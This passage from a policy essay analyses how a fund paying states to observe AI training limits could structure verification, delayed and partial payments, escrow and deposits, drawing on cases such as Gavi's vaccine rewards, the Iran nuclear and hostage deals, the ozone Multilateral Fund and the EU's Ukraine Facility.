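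A second inspection can also let violators off. In the worst case, each inspection catches half of all violations, and the payers act only on the quarter that both catch. The payment needed to deter the $15 billion violation would then rise from $11 billion to $14 billion a year. The real effect should be smaller, because a hall full of undeclared chips is hard to empty overnight, especially if officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles, as the draft treaty allows.

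Payers could also grade findings by severity. Daley proposes graduated consequences, beginning with measures such as closer inspection. A wrong serial number might lead to another visit, enough unexplained chip time for a prohibited run might freeze the next payment, and only a confirmed run would forfeit it. Without grades, payers might withhold money over minor problems, like the missing receipts in Olken's road audits. But a violator will try to make a serious breach look like a clerical error.

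The payers could also put the disputed payment into a holding account. A compliant state's payment would then be delayed but not lost, and the account could add interest. At a 2% error rate, such a state should expect less than one frozen payment in ten years. A violator would not receive the money during the dispute. This looks like the best response to a first finding, provided the dispute has a deadline. Otherwise payers could keep the money frozen by continuing to argue. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, but its article on disputes sets no deadline for the council's ruling.

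### How payment changes what people report

If a recipient reports the figures that trigger its payments, it will be tempted to adjust them. The best-known case involves Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries. From 2000, it offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and it relied on the governments' own counts.

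Lim and colleagues (2008) compared official immunization figures with household surveys in an analysis covering 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). In the countries with this Gavi support, governments reported immunizing nearly 14 million additional children, while the surveys indicated 7.4 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*. Gavi had paid about $290 million, but payments based on the surveys would have been about $150 million.

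The Center for Global Development noted that, of 51 eligible countries, six overstated their gains fourfold and ten others more than doubled them, while 23 overstated them by less and eight understated them. Poor record-keeping could explain some of this. In a commentary on the study, the economist David Bishai called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive". Gavi replied that the study had found no misuse of funds, but Gavi still froze the reward payments, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008).

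A later study, *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, used household surveys that governments had no financial reason to inflate, and estimated that Gavi's support raised coverage with the same vaccine by about 8 percentage points. So Gavi's money could pay for real vaccinations even while the rewards encouraged exaggerated counts.

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared official statistics with household surveys in several African countries. It concluded that governments misreported to donors who paid for vaccination rates, and that local providers misled their own governments. When countries replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, schools had a reason to exaggerate enrolment. The gap between official and survey figures had been 2.4 percentage points and grew by roughly 10 points, according to the Center for Global Development.

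A fund for AI restraint could pay for compliance that did not happen, because a government might leave a cluster off its register or a company might hide one from the government. Paying for each abandoned training run would be especially unwise, since the recipient could invent plans just to be paid for abandoning them. A flat payment avoids that problem, but it still requires some evidence from a source other than the recipient.

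Who pays the inspectors also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

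Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

An AI verifier faces pressure from both recipients and payers. A recipient that chose its inspectors would want lenient ones, as the plants did, while payers in the example save $2.5 billion whenever the verifier reports a violation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the accused state and its accuser must approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. A design closer to Gujarat's would fund the verifier several years ahead regardless of its findings, draw inspectors by lot from an agreed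 list and send a second team to repeat some of the checks. Repeat checks would work well for declared chips but less well for hidden sites, because both teams might miss the same building.

### How long to hold the money back

A prohibited training run can finish before anyone raises a concern. On 10,000 H100s it would take 28 hours, less time than the draft treaty gives an accused state to acknowledge a concern. Daley observes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Payers can still use that information if they have not yet paid.

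At a declared site, the verifier should find missing chip time within a quarter, when it checks the logs. A hidden site might stay secret until an employee talks. If the chance of discovering a hidden site were 20% a year, holding each payment back for one year would allow a fifth of such violations to be discovered before the money was paid. Holding it for three years would allow 49% to be discovered, and five years 67%.

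Delaying a payment reduces its value to the recipient. A state that discounts future money at 10% a year values $10 billion paid three years late at $7.5 billion. If it could earn $8 billion by training openly, it would not join. Without interest, the payers could withhold the whole payment for only a little over two years before the state would do better by training openly.

The payers could hold back part of each year's payment for longer. If they paid $8 billion a year once the verifier had checked the declared chips, and held another $2 billion from each year for five years in case a hidden site was found, the receiving state would still value the offer at about $9.2 billion a year. After five years, it would risk losing $10 billion in withheld payments as well as its future ones. The reserve would be smallest at the start, when the verifier is still looking for chips that the state acquired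 before it joined.

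## Payment in tranches

A schedule of tranches, or instalments, involves four choices. The payers can pay before or after the recipient meets its conditions, and the instalments can be equal or rise over time. If the recipient meets only some of its conditions, the payers can withhold all or part of the instalment. They can pay on fixed dates or whenever the recipient finishes a step.

Payment dates depend on what the payers are buying. If they are paying a state to move chips to a monitored facility, they can release the money on the day the move is finished, and a slower state is paid later. Keeping to a training limit has no completion date, so payments for it have to follow a fixed schedule, such as one per quarter.

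### Why divide a promise

The classic argument for paying in instalments comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever gives first may be cheated, and because both know this, they may never reach an agreement. If they split the million into many small gifts, each can test the other's good faith while risking no more than one small gift. The value of the exchanges still to come gives both a reason to continue.

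An AI agreement fits this pattern in part. The payers can split $100 billion over ten years into 40 quarterly payments of $2.5 billion, and the recipient also limits its AI training quarter by quarter. If the recipient openly leaves the agreement, the payers lose at most one instalment, and if the payers stop paying, the recipient has limited its training for one quarter without compensation.

But the gain from a secret violation cannot be split into instalments. A state with 10,000 H100 chips can finish a prohibited run in 28 hours and then has the whole gain, however small each payment is. Small instalments therefore protect each side if the other openly quits the agreement, but deterring secret cheating depends on the total that the recipient still stands to lose.

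### Staying one payment behind

In the earlier example, the verifier has a 50% chance of finding a violation worth $15 billion to the state, so deterring it takes a stake of $30 billion. Future payments give the state a stake of only $20 billion, because it receives $10 billion a year for ten years but could instead earn $8 billion a year by training openly.

Paying at the start of each year makes this worse. A state that violates the day after a payment keeps that year's $10 billion whatever the verifier finds, so its stake falls to $10 billion. Paying in arrears, after the verifier has checked the year, raises the stake to $30 billion, which just satisfies the compliance condition. The state has already gone a year without training but has not yet received its $10 billion, so if the verifier finds a violation, the state loses that money as well as the $20 billion.

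However, the extra $10 billion is at risk only until the payers release it, so a state planning a violation would wait until the day after a payment. The payers can keep money at risk by always staying one payment behind, releasing the first year's money at the end of the second year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the extra year's delay reduces the value of $10 billion to about $9.1 billion, which is still more than the state could earn by training openly.

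Smaller instalments weaken the effect. If the payers stayed one quarterly payment behind, they would hold only $2.5 billion, and the stake would be $22.5 billion. Schelling favoured small steps so that neither side would have much to lose at any moment, but deterrence requires the recipient to have a lot to lose. A fund can pay quarterly and still hold a full year's payments, but then the recipient has to trust the payers with four instalments instead of one.

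### The last years of an agreement

Staying one payment behind is enough only briefly. A year later, with nine years remaining, future payments are worth $18 billion more than training openly, and the stake has fallen to $28 billion. The stake then falls by another $2 billion a year, so the payers must withhold more each year to make up the difference.

| Years left | Stake from future payments ($ billion) | Money the payers must already be holding ($ billion) |
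|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 28 |

With two years left, the state must have $26 billion of already earned money at risk, which is more than two and a half years' payments. The payers could build up this sum without spending more in total. They would start with one year's payment in hand, then pay out $8 billion a year and hold back the other $2 billion. The stake would then stay at $30 billion throughout, and the state would collect that amount on the last day.

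That final payment creates two difficulties. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year values $30 billion paid in ten years at only $11.6 billion today, so the payers would have to add interest. The state must also trust them to pay after they have received all the restraint they were paying for, when a finding of violation in the last quarter would save them $30 billion. A third party could hold the money, but someone would still have to decide whether the state had complied.

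A successor agreement could replace a large final payment. Suppose two years are left, the payers are one payment behind, and the state thinks they may renew the deal for ten more years on the same terms. The money owed and the last two years put $14 billion at risk, and renewal, if certain, would add $20 billion. The state would have to think renewal at least 80% likely for the total at risk to reach $30 billion. Payers could keep the amount at risk from falling as the agreement nears its end by extending it by one year after each year of verified compliance, so that ten years always remain. But they would be committing to pay for much longer, and each extension would give both sides a chance to renegotiate the price.

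The problem may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the $15 billion gain could shrink as the agreement nears its end. If an illegal model earned $1.5 billion a year while the limit lasted and lost its special value afterwards, a violation with two years left would be worth only $3 billion. A stake of $6 billion would deter it, and one of the late payments would more than cover that. The last years are dangerous mainly if a secret programme would give the state a head start when the limit expires. That advantage might be modest for commercial services, but it could be the main reason to cheat if the state wants the model for military use.

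### Iran's frozen money

The interim nuclear deal with Iran included a payment calendar and was meant to lead to a successor agreement. Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) concluded this Joint Plan of Action in November 2013, after a deadlock that began in November 2011, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20%, a level from which weapons-grade material can be made fairly quickly, and to enrich no further than 5%. It also had to eliminate its stock of 20% enriched uranium within six months of 20 January 2014.

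In return, Iran would receive $4.2 billion of its own money that sanctions had blocked abroad, beginning with $550 million on 1 February, according to Dawn's *US explains nuclear deal with Iran*. Of the eight instalments, six paid for restraint. These were $550 million each and came on set dates about five weeks apart, the last on the final day. The other two, of $450 million each, paid for physical steps and depended on Iran's progress in diluting part of the 20% stock.

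The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, confirmed in January 2014 that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5%. Iran received the first instalment in February, as The Jordan Times' *Iran gets first instalment of frozen assets* reported. In July the IAEA confirmed that Iran had diluted or converted its whole stock of uranium gas enriched to 20%. The two sides then extended the deal twice, first for four months with $2.8 billion in payments, then until the middle of 2015 with $700 million a month. They would have been very unlikely to do so if the first series of payments had failed.

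The first six months also averaged $700 million a month, so Iran did not get a higher monthly rate by prolonging the talks, although it agreed to some further steps in exchange for the extensions.

The last $550 million gave Iran little reason to keep complying to the end. Iran had roughly $100 billion in foreign reserves, most of which it could not access, and could hope to recover far more through a lasting settlement. It reached one in July 2015, though the United States left that agreement three years later. The interim deal supports the idea that the prospect of a successor agreement can keep a recipient compliant through the final months of a short-term deal.

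The money already belonged to Iran, so the case is limited as evidence about compensation. The six powers did not have to ask their parliaments for $4.2 billion, and Iran had a claim to the funds whether or not it limited enrichment. Few states that might accept an AI training limit have large sums frozen abroad, so payers would have to raise new money for them every year. The IAEA was also checking declared sites and a known stock of uranium, which is more like counting registered chips than looking for hidden ones.

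### Tonnes and tranches in the ozone fund

The Multilateral Fund has the best record of tranches paid with other countries' money over decades. Wealthier countries set it up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to pay developing countries' costs of giving up those chemicals. Much of its recent work concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are used mainly in cooling equipment and foam.

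Each country signs an agreement with the Fund's executive committee that sets yearly limits on consumption and a matching schedule of payments. One such agreement, published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, required a country to cut its use of HCFCs to 16,978.9 tonnes by January 2015, with each tonne weighted by how much ozone the chemical destroys. The country also gave up the right to request further funding for the consumption the agreement covered. A clause like this would be useful in an AI agreement because it would, at least on paper, stop a country from requesting money twice for the same restraint.

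Under the standard agreement, the committee releases a tranche only if the country has met its ceilings for the relevant years and an independent party has verified the figures. The country must also show good progress on the work the previous tranche paid for and submit a plan for the next one. If it has exceeded a ceiling, the committee may reduce its funding by a fixed amount for each excess kilogram. At a hypothetical rate of $100 per kilogram, an excess of 10 tonnes would cost the country $1 million. More recent agreements cap the reduction at the size of the tranche the country is requesting.

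Unlike total forfeiture, a sliding penalty gives a country that has already exceeded its ceiling a reason to stop. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a country that had used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on a model would lose no more by continuing to 10^25. However, a sliding scale for AI would need to start high, because even a small excess may produce a prohibited model. A cap of one tranche would be far too low, since in the running example it would limit the loss to $10 billion, when deterrence requires $30 billion.

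Delays seem to be routine. The executive committee noted at its 75th meeting that some countries had several tranche requests pending at once because their work had fallen far behind, according to a report for the treaty's 2016 meeting posted on the Ozone Secretariat's website. Such a country is paid late and can catch up, without anyone having to accuse it of a violation.

If unspent money reduces what donors must contribute next time, they also save money when recipients fall behind. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) puts the Fund's budget for 2021–2023 at $540 million, including $65 million left over from earlier years. It projects about $300 million in leftovers for 2024–2026, including $246 million from 2018–2020 that a revised funding agreement had left unspent. To remove donors' temptation to save this way, an AI fund could promise undelivered money to other recipients.

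Countries have more than met the Fund's targets. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) put the latest HCFC consumption of all 147 developing countries under the treaty at 12,857 weighted tonnes, against a 2024 ceiling of roughly 23,000. But the agency was worried that recorded production had exceeded recorded consumption every year since 2014, by a total of 19,976 tonnes, enough for 1.7 years at the level permitted in 2025. The Fund's inspectors check what countries say they consume, and an illegal trade in another ozone-depleting chemical went unnoticed in China for years. A verifier for AI could usefully make the same comparison between the chips that factories ship and the chips that states register.

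The tranches themselves probably account for little of this success. The Fund pays only the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, so a country loses little if a payment is withheld. The availability of substitutes and the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it probably did more to keep members compliant. A state cannot yet use its compensation to buy a substitute for a frontier AI model, unless the payers offer access to their own models.

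### Partial payment in Ukraine

The European Union has been testing a more elaborate schedule since 2024. Its Ukraine Facility offers Ukraine about €50 billion in grants and loans until 2027, and most of the money depends on a list of reforms and investments with quarterly deadlines. At first it was unclear what a missed reform should cost. The European Commission's *Methodology for handling the partial fulfilment of steps in the Ukraine Plan* (2025) settled this with a formula:

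amount withheld for a missed reform = c × (instalment ÷ number of steps)

The weight c is 2 for a law that parliament must pass and 1 for any other reform, such as a government strategy or a new computer system. For investments, the EU withholds the amount by which Ukraine has fallen short. Ukraine then has 12 months to complete a missed step and collect the money. If it fails, it has two months to respond, after which the EU's member states can cancel the amount permanently. If Ukraine reverses an earlier reform, the EU deducts the corresponding sum from the next instalment.

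The EU applied this in the summer of 2025. Ukraine had met 13 of 16 steps for its fourth instalment and had hoped for €4.5 billion, but the Commission proposed €3.05 billion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU cuts next Ukraine Facility aid tranche over delayed reforms*. Missing 19% of the steps thus reduced the payment by 32%. Ukraine soon completed one of the missing steps, and in November the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) recommended releasing €597 million for it. The grace period worked as intended in that case, though Ukraine might have passed the reform anyway because it also wants to join the EU.

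Other steps took longer. By 2026, about €300 million depended on Ukraine hiring more judges for its anti-corruption court by 30 June. More than €380 million depended on passing a law on checking judges' declarations of integrity by 29 September. Censor.NET's *Ukraine risks losing part of EU aid for first time* reported both deadlines. Ukraine needed 24 more judges, but its selection panel approved only 22 candidates, and there was no time for another competition.

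Under the original rules, reaching 22 out of a target of 24 earned no credit. A Ukrainian deputy minister told Європейська правда that the Commission agreed this was wrong, and that new rules would allow credit for a numerical target that Ukraine had largely met (*ЄС внесе зміни в свої правила, щоб Україна не втратила гроші*, 2026). The new rules would also apply to the court, even though its original deadline had passed a year earlier.

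The EU had already relaxed the formula in another way. Ukraine met only 11 of 20 steps for its seventh instalment but had finished four later steps early, so the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1204* (2026) reduced the amount withheld by €392.5 million. It also mentioned the strain that Russian attacks were putting on Ukraine's parliament and administration. EEAS's *Council amends Ukraine Plan to reflect more than €8 billion* announced that in July the EU also added €8.3 billion for 2026, along with further reform steps.

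The conditions still had consequences. *Unmet EU reform requirements cost Ukraine about 5 billion euros, Zerkal says* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports ambassador Lana Zerkal's estimate that delays had cost Ukraine about €5 billion by 6 October 2026. Six weeks later the EU made its largest payment yet, €7.9 billion, which brought the total since mid-2024 to €40 billion, according to *EU delivers largest-ever €7.9 billion aid package to bolster Ukraine reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The EU was evidently willing to withhold hundreds of millions at a time from a country at war. Partial payment makes a penalty smaller but more credible, because the EU would have found it much harder to withhold everything over a few missing judges, and Ukraine would have known that.

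This approach would suit some of an AI fund's conditions. If a state files its chip register three weeks late or is slow to pass a law on inspections, payers could withhold part of the instalment and release it when the state complies. The approach would not suit the ban on prohibited training, because the penalty would be too small to deter a violation. With ten conditions attached to a quarterly payment of $2.5 billion, the EU's formula would withhold $500 million for missing a double-weighted one, a sixtieth of the $30 billion stake needed for deterrence in the example. A twelve-month grace period would not help either, because a state cannot undo a training run by complying later.

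Giving credit for nearly meeting a target is also riskier with chips than with judges. A state with 100,000 H100s that registered 99% of them would have 1,000 unregistered chips, enough to complete a prohibited training run in 12 days. A state also cannot earn credit for finishing early, because it cannot comply with next year's training limits in advance. An AI contract would probably need a list of administrative duties, with payers reducing an instalment if the state misses one, and a short list of violations that put all the withheld money at risk.

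### When the recipient doubts the payers

These calculations all assume that the recipient expects to be paid. If the state in the example thinks that each payment has only an 80% chance of arriving, it values $10 billion a year at $8 billion, no more than it could earn by training openly. Paying later strengthens deterrence in these calculations, but it also gives such a state even more reason to doubt that the money will arrive.

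An experiment in the Indian state of Punjab suggests that this can matter a great deal. Farmers there burn the stubble left after the rice harvest, which is the cheapest way to clear a field but badly pollutes the air across northern India. India banned the practice in 2015, with little success. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2022) tested whether payments would work better, in a trial with about 1,700 farmers in 171 villages.

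Some farmers received a standard contract, which paid them after someone verified that they had cleared their fields without burning. Others received part of the money up front, with no conditions, and the rest after verification. In a summary of the trial, *New intervention* gives the standard payment as $12 an acre and the upfront share as 25% or 50%. A farmer who had received half up front therefore had only $6 an acre to lose by burning.

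NBER's *Paying Indian Farmers Not to Burn Agricultural Residue* reports that part payment up front raised the share of farmers who did not burn by 11.5 percentage points compared with farmers who had no contract. The standard contract raised it by 0.8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Farmers offered part payment up front therefore burned less than those offered the standard contract, even though part of their payment did not depend on compliance. Almost all the money spent on the standard contract went to farmers who would not have burned anyway.

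VoxDev's *Reducing air pollution* describes two possible reasons. Farmers may not have had the cash to rent machines to deal with the stubble, or they may not have trusted the payers to make the conditional payment. An advance helps with both problems, so comparing the contracts cannot by itself show how much of the effect came from trust. The earlier trial in Uganda, where purely conditional payments halved the loss of trees, suggests that cash mattered, because forest owners do not need to rent machines to leave trees standing. But the Ugandan owners may also have trusted their payers more.

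Except in the poorest countries, a government can usually borrow the money to register its chips, so a shortage of cash should matter less than it did in Punjab. Distrust could matter more. A farmer risks one season's payment from a research project, while a country would be relying on foreign parliaments to vote for the money every year for a decade. It would also know that the paying governments stood to gain if it fell behind in AI. An advance would show that they had raised some money, but not that they would raise it again.

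The effect of 11.5 points means that the advance changed the behaviour of only about one farmer in nine, although all of them received the unconditional part. States might also take a signing payment and then carry on as before, as most farmers did.

If the payers in the example took a $5 billion advance out of the money they were holding back, the stake would fall from $30 billion to $25 billion, and the verifier would have to catch 60% of violations instead of 50%. If they paid the $5 billion on top, the stake would stay the same, but the agreement would cost them $5 billion more. As a compromise, the EU advanced Ukraine €1.89 billion and gradually deducted it from later instalments. An AI fund could do the same, releasing the advance when a state opens its data centres and registers its chips, so that the payers at least receive something they can count. The stake would be lowest at the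 beginning and would recover as the state repaid the advance.

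## Escrow and deposits

A recipient that doubts that it will be paid may be more willing to join if the payers have already put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the verifier reports. A deposit protects the payers from a recipient that cheats. The recipient hands over money or assets, which it gets back if it complies and loses if the verifier finds a violation.

In the running example, a state that gives each $10 billion payment only an 80% chance of arriving has nothing at stake, because it values the ten payments at $80 billion, the same as training openly. If escrow raised its confidence to 95%, it would value the payments at $95 billion, and its stake would be $15 billion. Escrow can raise the stake to at most $20 billion, when the state is certain of being paid, but deterring the $15 billion violation at 50% detection requires a stake of $30 billion.

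A $10 billion deposit makes up the rest. A state that violates gains $15 billion and collects an average of $90 billion from the payments or from open training, but it has a 50% chance of losing the deposit. Violating is therefore worth $100 billion, the same as complying, so the deposit just satisfies the compliance condition. Raising the stake by the same amount through larger payments would cost the payers another $10 billion over the decade.

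The deposit is large enough only at the start. After that it would have to grow by $2 billion a year, like the sums that payers hold back when they delay instalments. Money that a recipient has earned but not yet received works just like a deposit, except that a deposit is available from the first day, before the recipient has earned anything.

If the account pays 4% interest and the state discounts future money at 10% a year, getting its $10 billion deposit back with interest after ten years is worth $5.7 billion to it today. Tying up the money therefore costs it $4.3 billion. At the same discount rate, the payments leave it about $12.3 billion better off than training openly, so it should still join.

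If a state forfeited its $10 billion deposit at the first finding of a violation, the 55% risk of a false alarm over ten years would mean an average loss of $5.5 billion for a compliant state, on top of any payments it missed. Forfeiture should therefore wait until the finding is confirmed. Payers also should not keep the deposit, since they would then gain $10 billion from an accusation that already saves them money. Giving forfeited deposits to an unrelated cause, such as vaccination, would remove that incentive.

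### What an escrow agreement must settle

The payers don't have to put $100 billion into escrow at once. They can deposit $10 billion before each year begins, so the recipient always has that year's money in escrow before it complies. If the payers miss a deposit, the recipient can leave without losing anything. But it still has to guess whether later payments will come, so one year's escrow secures only a small part of what is at stake.

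The money should be held by a body that neither side can give orders to. A bank in a payer's country has to obey that country's courts and sanctions. Moving the account abroad may not help if the money is in dollars, because most large dollar transfers pass through American banks, and the United States can stop them. If the United States were one of the payers, a recipient might reasonably ask for part of the money in gold or other currencies. The country where the account is held would also have to prevent the recipient's private creditors from seizing the balance.

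The escrow holder, such as a bank, should pay on receipt of a certificate from the verifier, which is much safer than having to judge compliance itself. The certificate must therefore cover something the verifier can establish. The agreement must also provide for cases where no certificate arrives, perhaps because the verifier's council is deadlocked. The money could stay in the account while arbitrators decide, with a deadline and a default outcome if they miss it.

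At 4%, $10 billion in escrow earns $400 million a year. If the payers keep that interest, they profit from every delay in payment. It would be fairer for the interest to go to whoever receives the principal.

### The Algiers Accords

The best-known escrow between hostile governments ended the Iran hostage crisis. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. By January 1981 Iran was willing to release its 52 remaining hostages and the United States was willing to release money, but neither trusted the other to go first. Algeria acted as intermediary, and the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out the exchange.

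The United States moved Iranian assets worth $7.955 billion, including about 1.6 million ounces of gold, into escrow. The account was at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986). Once the Algerian bank reported that the full sum had arrived, Iran had to release the hostages immediately. After Algeria's government certified that they had left Iran safely, its central bank would tell the Bank of England to pay.

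Iran received about $2.87 billion, or 36% of the money, straight away. Of the rest, the agreement sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans to Iran from groups of banks, and kept $1.418 billion in escrow for debts that Iran and the banks had yet to agree on.

Until Algeria issued the certificate, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and the captives left within those 72 hours, Iran would still get its money. If they did not leave in time, or if Iran cancelled, everything would go back to the United States. The United States therefore could not withdraw the money just as the plane was about to leave.

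The captives left on 20 January, the day after the agreement. Algeria had to certify only that one event, which its officials could see and Iran could not easily reverse. This kind of escrow would suit a payment for moving chips to a monitored facility much better than a payment for ten years of restraint, which offers no single event to certify.

A second account worked more like a deposit. A new tribunal in The Hague would decide claims by American companies and citizens against Iran, and Iran had to keep money set aside to pay the awards. In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank. The bank put $1 billion into a security account and sent the rest to Iran. Whenever the account's balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

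Iran replenished the account for years. Then, on 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in September 1993 and waited more than seven years for a ruling. Iran argued that the account held enough, because the two remaining private claims totaled at most $62 million before interest. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) and found that Iran had been in breach since 1992. But it refused to order Iran to pay, saying that it expected Iran to comply.

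Iran may have been right that the extra money was unnecessary, so the breach may not have harmed anyone. Still, the money already in the account was much more useful to the claimants than Iran's duty to add to it. An AI fund should probably collect the full deposit at the start and add to it by withholding part of each payment instead of asking the recipient to send more.

The legal arrangements for the security account were more careful than the enforcement. The parties waived immunity from lawsuits over the account and allowed disputes to go to the tribunal or the courts in Amsterdam. A treaty published by Officiële Bekendmakingen (1981), the Dutch government's official publications service, gave the banks running the account immunity from jurisdiction. Interest went into a separate account, and the tribunal let Iran use that interest to top up the security account.

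### Iran's money in Qatar

A later transfer better tests whether a third-party account can bind a powerful payer. In September 2023, Iran and the United States exchanged prisoners, and about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar. Iran could spend it only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, under American oversight. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and within a week the United States and Qatar had reportedly agreed to deny Iran access to the account. Iran had already freed the American prisoners and could not undo their release.

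The $6 billion was still in dispute in June 2026, when Washington and Tehran signed an initial deal to end a war. Under the deal, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell oil freely, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). A US official called the deal "pay-for-performance" and said Iran would receive no frozen funds until it met its commitments, according to The New Indian Express' *US likely to release frozen Iranian assets worth 12 billion dollars* (2026). The News International's *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (2026) described a plan to let Iran spend the $6 billion on humanitarian goods, possibly as a model for releasing more of an estimated $100 billion.

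The parties soon publicly disagreed about the terms of their agreement. At the end of June, Iran's president announced that the $6 billion would return to Iran, while US officials said they had not released any frozen assets (Subash, 2026, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar*). Qatar said the money had not gone to Tehran and was still subject to the 2023 agreement (Sky News Arabia, *6 مليارات دولار.. قطر تكشف مصير أموال إيرانية مجمدة*).

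Talks in Doha on releasing part of Iran's frozen funds ended on 1 July, with Iran accusing the United States of violating the June deal (*Iran-Qatar Talks Focus on $6B Frozen Assets, US MoU Breaches*, 2026). On 31 October, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Iran's foreign minister was still demanding the release of all its frozen funds, including those in Qatar, as a condition for negotiations (*Иран потребовал разморозить все свои замороженные средства*, 2026).

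Holding the money in Qatar did not stop the United States from blocking it, but this was a weak form of escrow because no certificate from a neutral body would have obliged Qatar to pay Iran. In 1981, by contrast, Algeria's certificate triggered the payment. A proper release rule would help a recipient, though perhaps not enough. Qatar depends on the United States for its security, and its banks could hardly ignore American sanctions. Before the June deal, the US Treasury was planning to use Iranian assets to help US allies in the Gulf recover from damage caused by Iran, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Treasury Department plans to use Iranian assets to help U.S. Gulf allies*.

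Time also mattered, because the main payment in 1981 depended on events over roughly a day, while the money in Qatar has been exposed to political risk for more than three years. A ten-year AI agreement would be closer to the Qatar case. The payers could reduce the risk by releasing money every quarter, but they may need to hold back as much as $30 billion near the end to deter violations. Splitting that sum between holders in several countries would at least prevent any single government from freezing all of it.

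*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might share the benefits of AI, lists escrow as one way to make commitments credible. It also warns that a country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, and that others may refuse to make deals if they expect this. Escrow works well against the risk that a parliament fails to approve the money, but poorly against a payer that can intimidate the escrow holder. The payers in an AI agreement may well include the two countries most able to do that.

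### Deposits in environmental agreements

Economists have mostly studied deposits as a way to enforce agreements on public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit every country whether or not it contributes. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, proposed a two-stage scheme. Countries first decide whether to pay a deposit. If they all pay, each gets its deposit back when it contributes its agreed share. If any country refuses, the others get their deposits back and there is no agreement.

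Suppose five countries could each spend $10 billion on cutting emissions, and each contribution would bring every country $4 billion in benefits. (These numbers are invented.) If all five contribute, each spends $10 billion and gains $20 billion. But a country that keeps its money saves $10 billion and loses only $4 billion, so without enforcement nobody contributes. A deposit of more than $6 billion, forfeited by any country that doesn't contribute, makes contributing the better choice. Refusing to pay the deposit doesn't help either, because the agreement then collapses and the country loses the net $10 billion it would have gained.

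The rule that everyone must join deters countries from refusing, but it also lets any one of them block the whole agreement or demand concessions for its signature. It would therefore be hard to use for a global training limit. It might suit three or four regional rivals that want advanced AI mainly because their neighbours might get it.

*A Credible Compliance Enforcement System for the Climate Regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) proposes that countries pay a deposit when they ratify a climate agreement and add to it every year until the period covered by their targets begins. They would get the money back at the end of that period if they had met the targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. It could escape this penalty by leaving. Canada announced its withdrawal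 in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. With a deposit, a country could not avoid the penalty by leaving, provided that the rules deny refunds to countries that leave early.

The annual additions are a weak point, given what happened to Iran's security account. They would be less of a problem in this scheme, because countries would make them before the targets applied, and a country that stopped paying would reveal its intentions early.

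*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) reports a laboratory test of refundable deposits. Participants took the role of countries deciding whether to contribute to a public good, and those who had paid a deposit got it back only if they contributed as agreed. The experiment found that deposits could sustain cooperation without an outside authority to punish cheats.

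This is useful evidence that people respond to deposits much as the theory predicts. But laboratory experiments avoid the two main difficulties of an AI agreement, because the experimenter can see who has contributed and has no reason to keep the deposits. In an AI agreement, a verifier may miss a hidden data centre, and a government may not trust a foreign bank with $10 billion.

### Would tempted states refuse to pay in?

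If states tempted to violate refuse to pay a deposit, the scheme is left with members that would have complied anyway. This is a serious problem for climate agreements, because a country that stays out still benefits from other countries' cuts. It is less serious if members receive payments. The state in the example is $20 billion better off complying than training openly, but it gets that gain only if it pays the deposit. Even if it is tempted to cheat, it can join, comply and get its deposit back.

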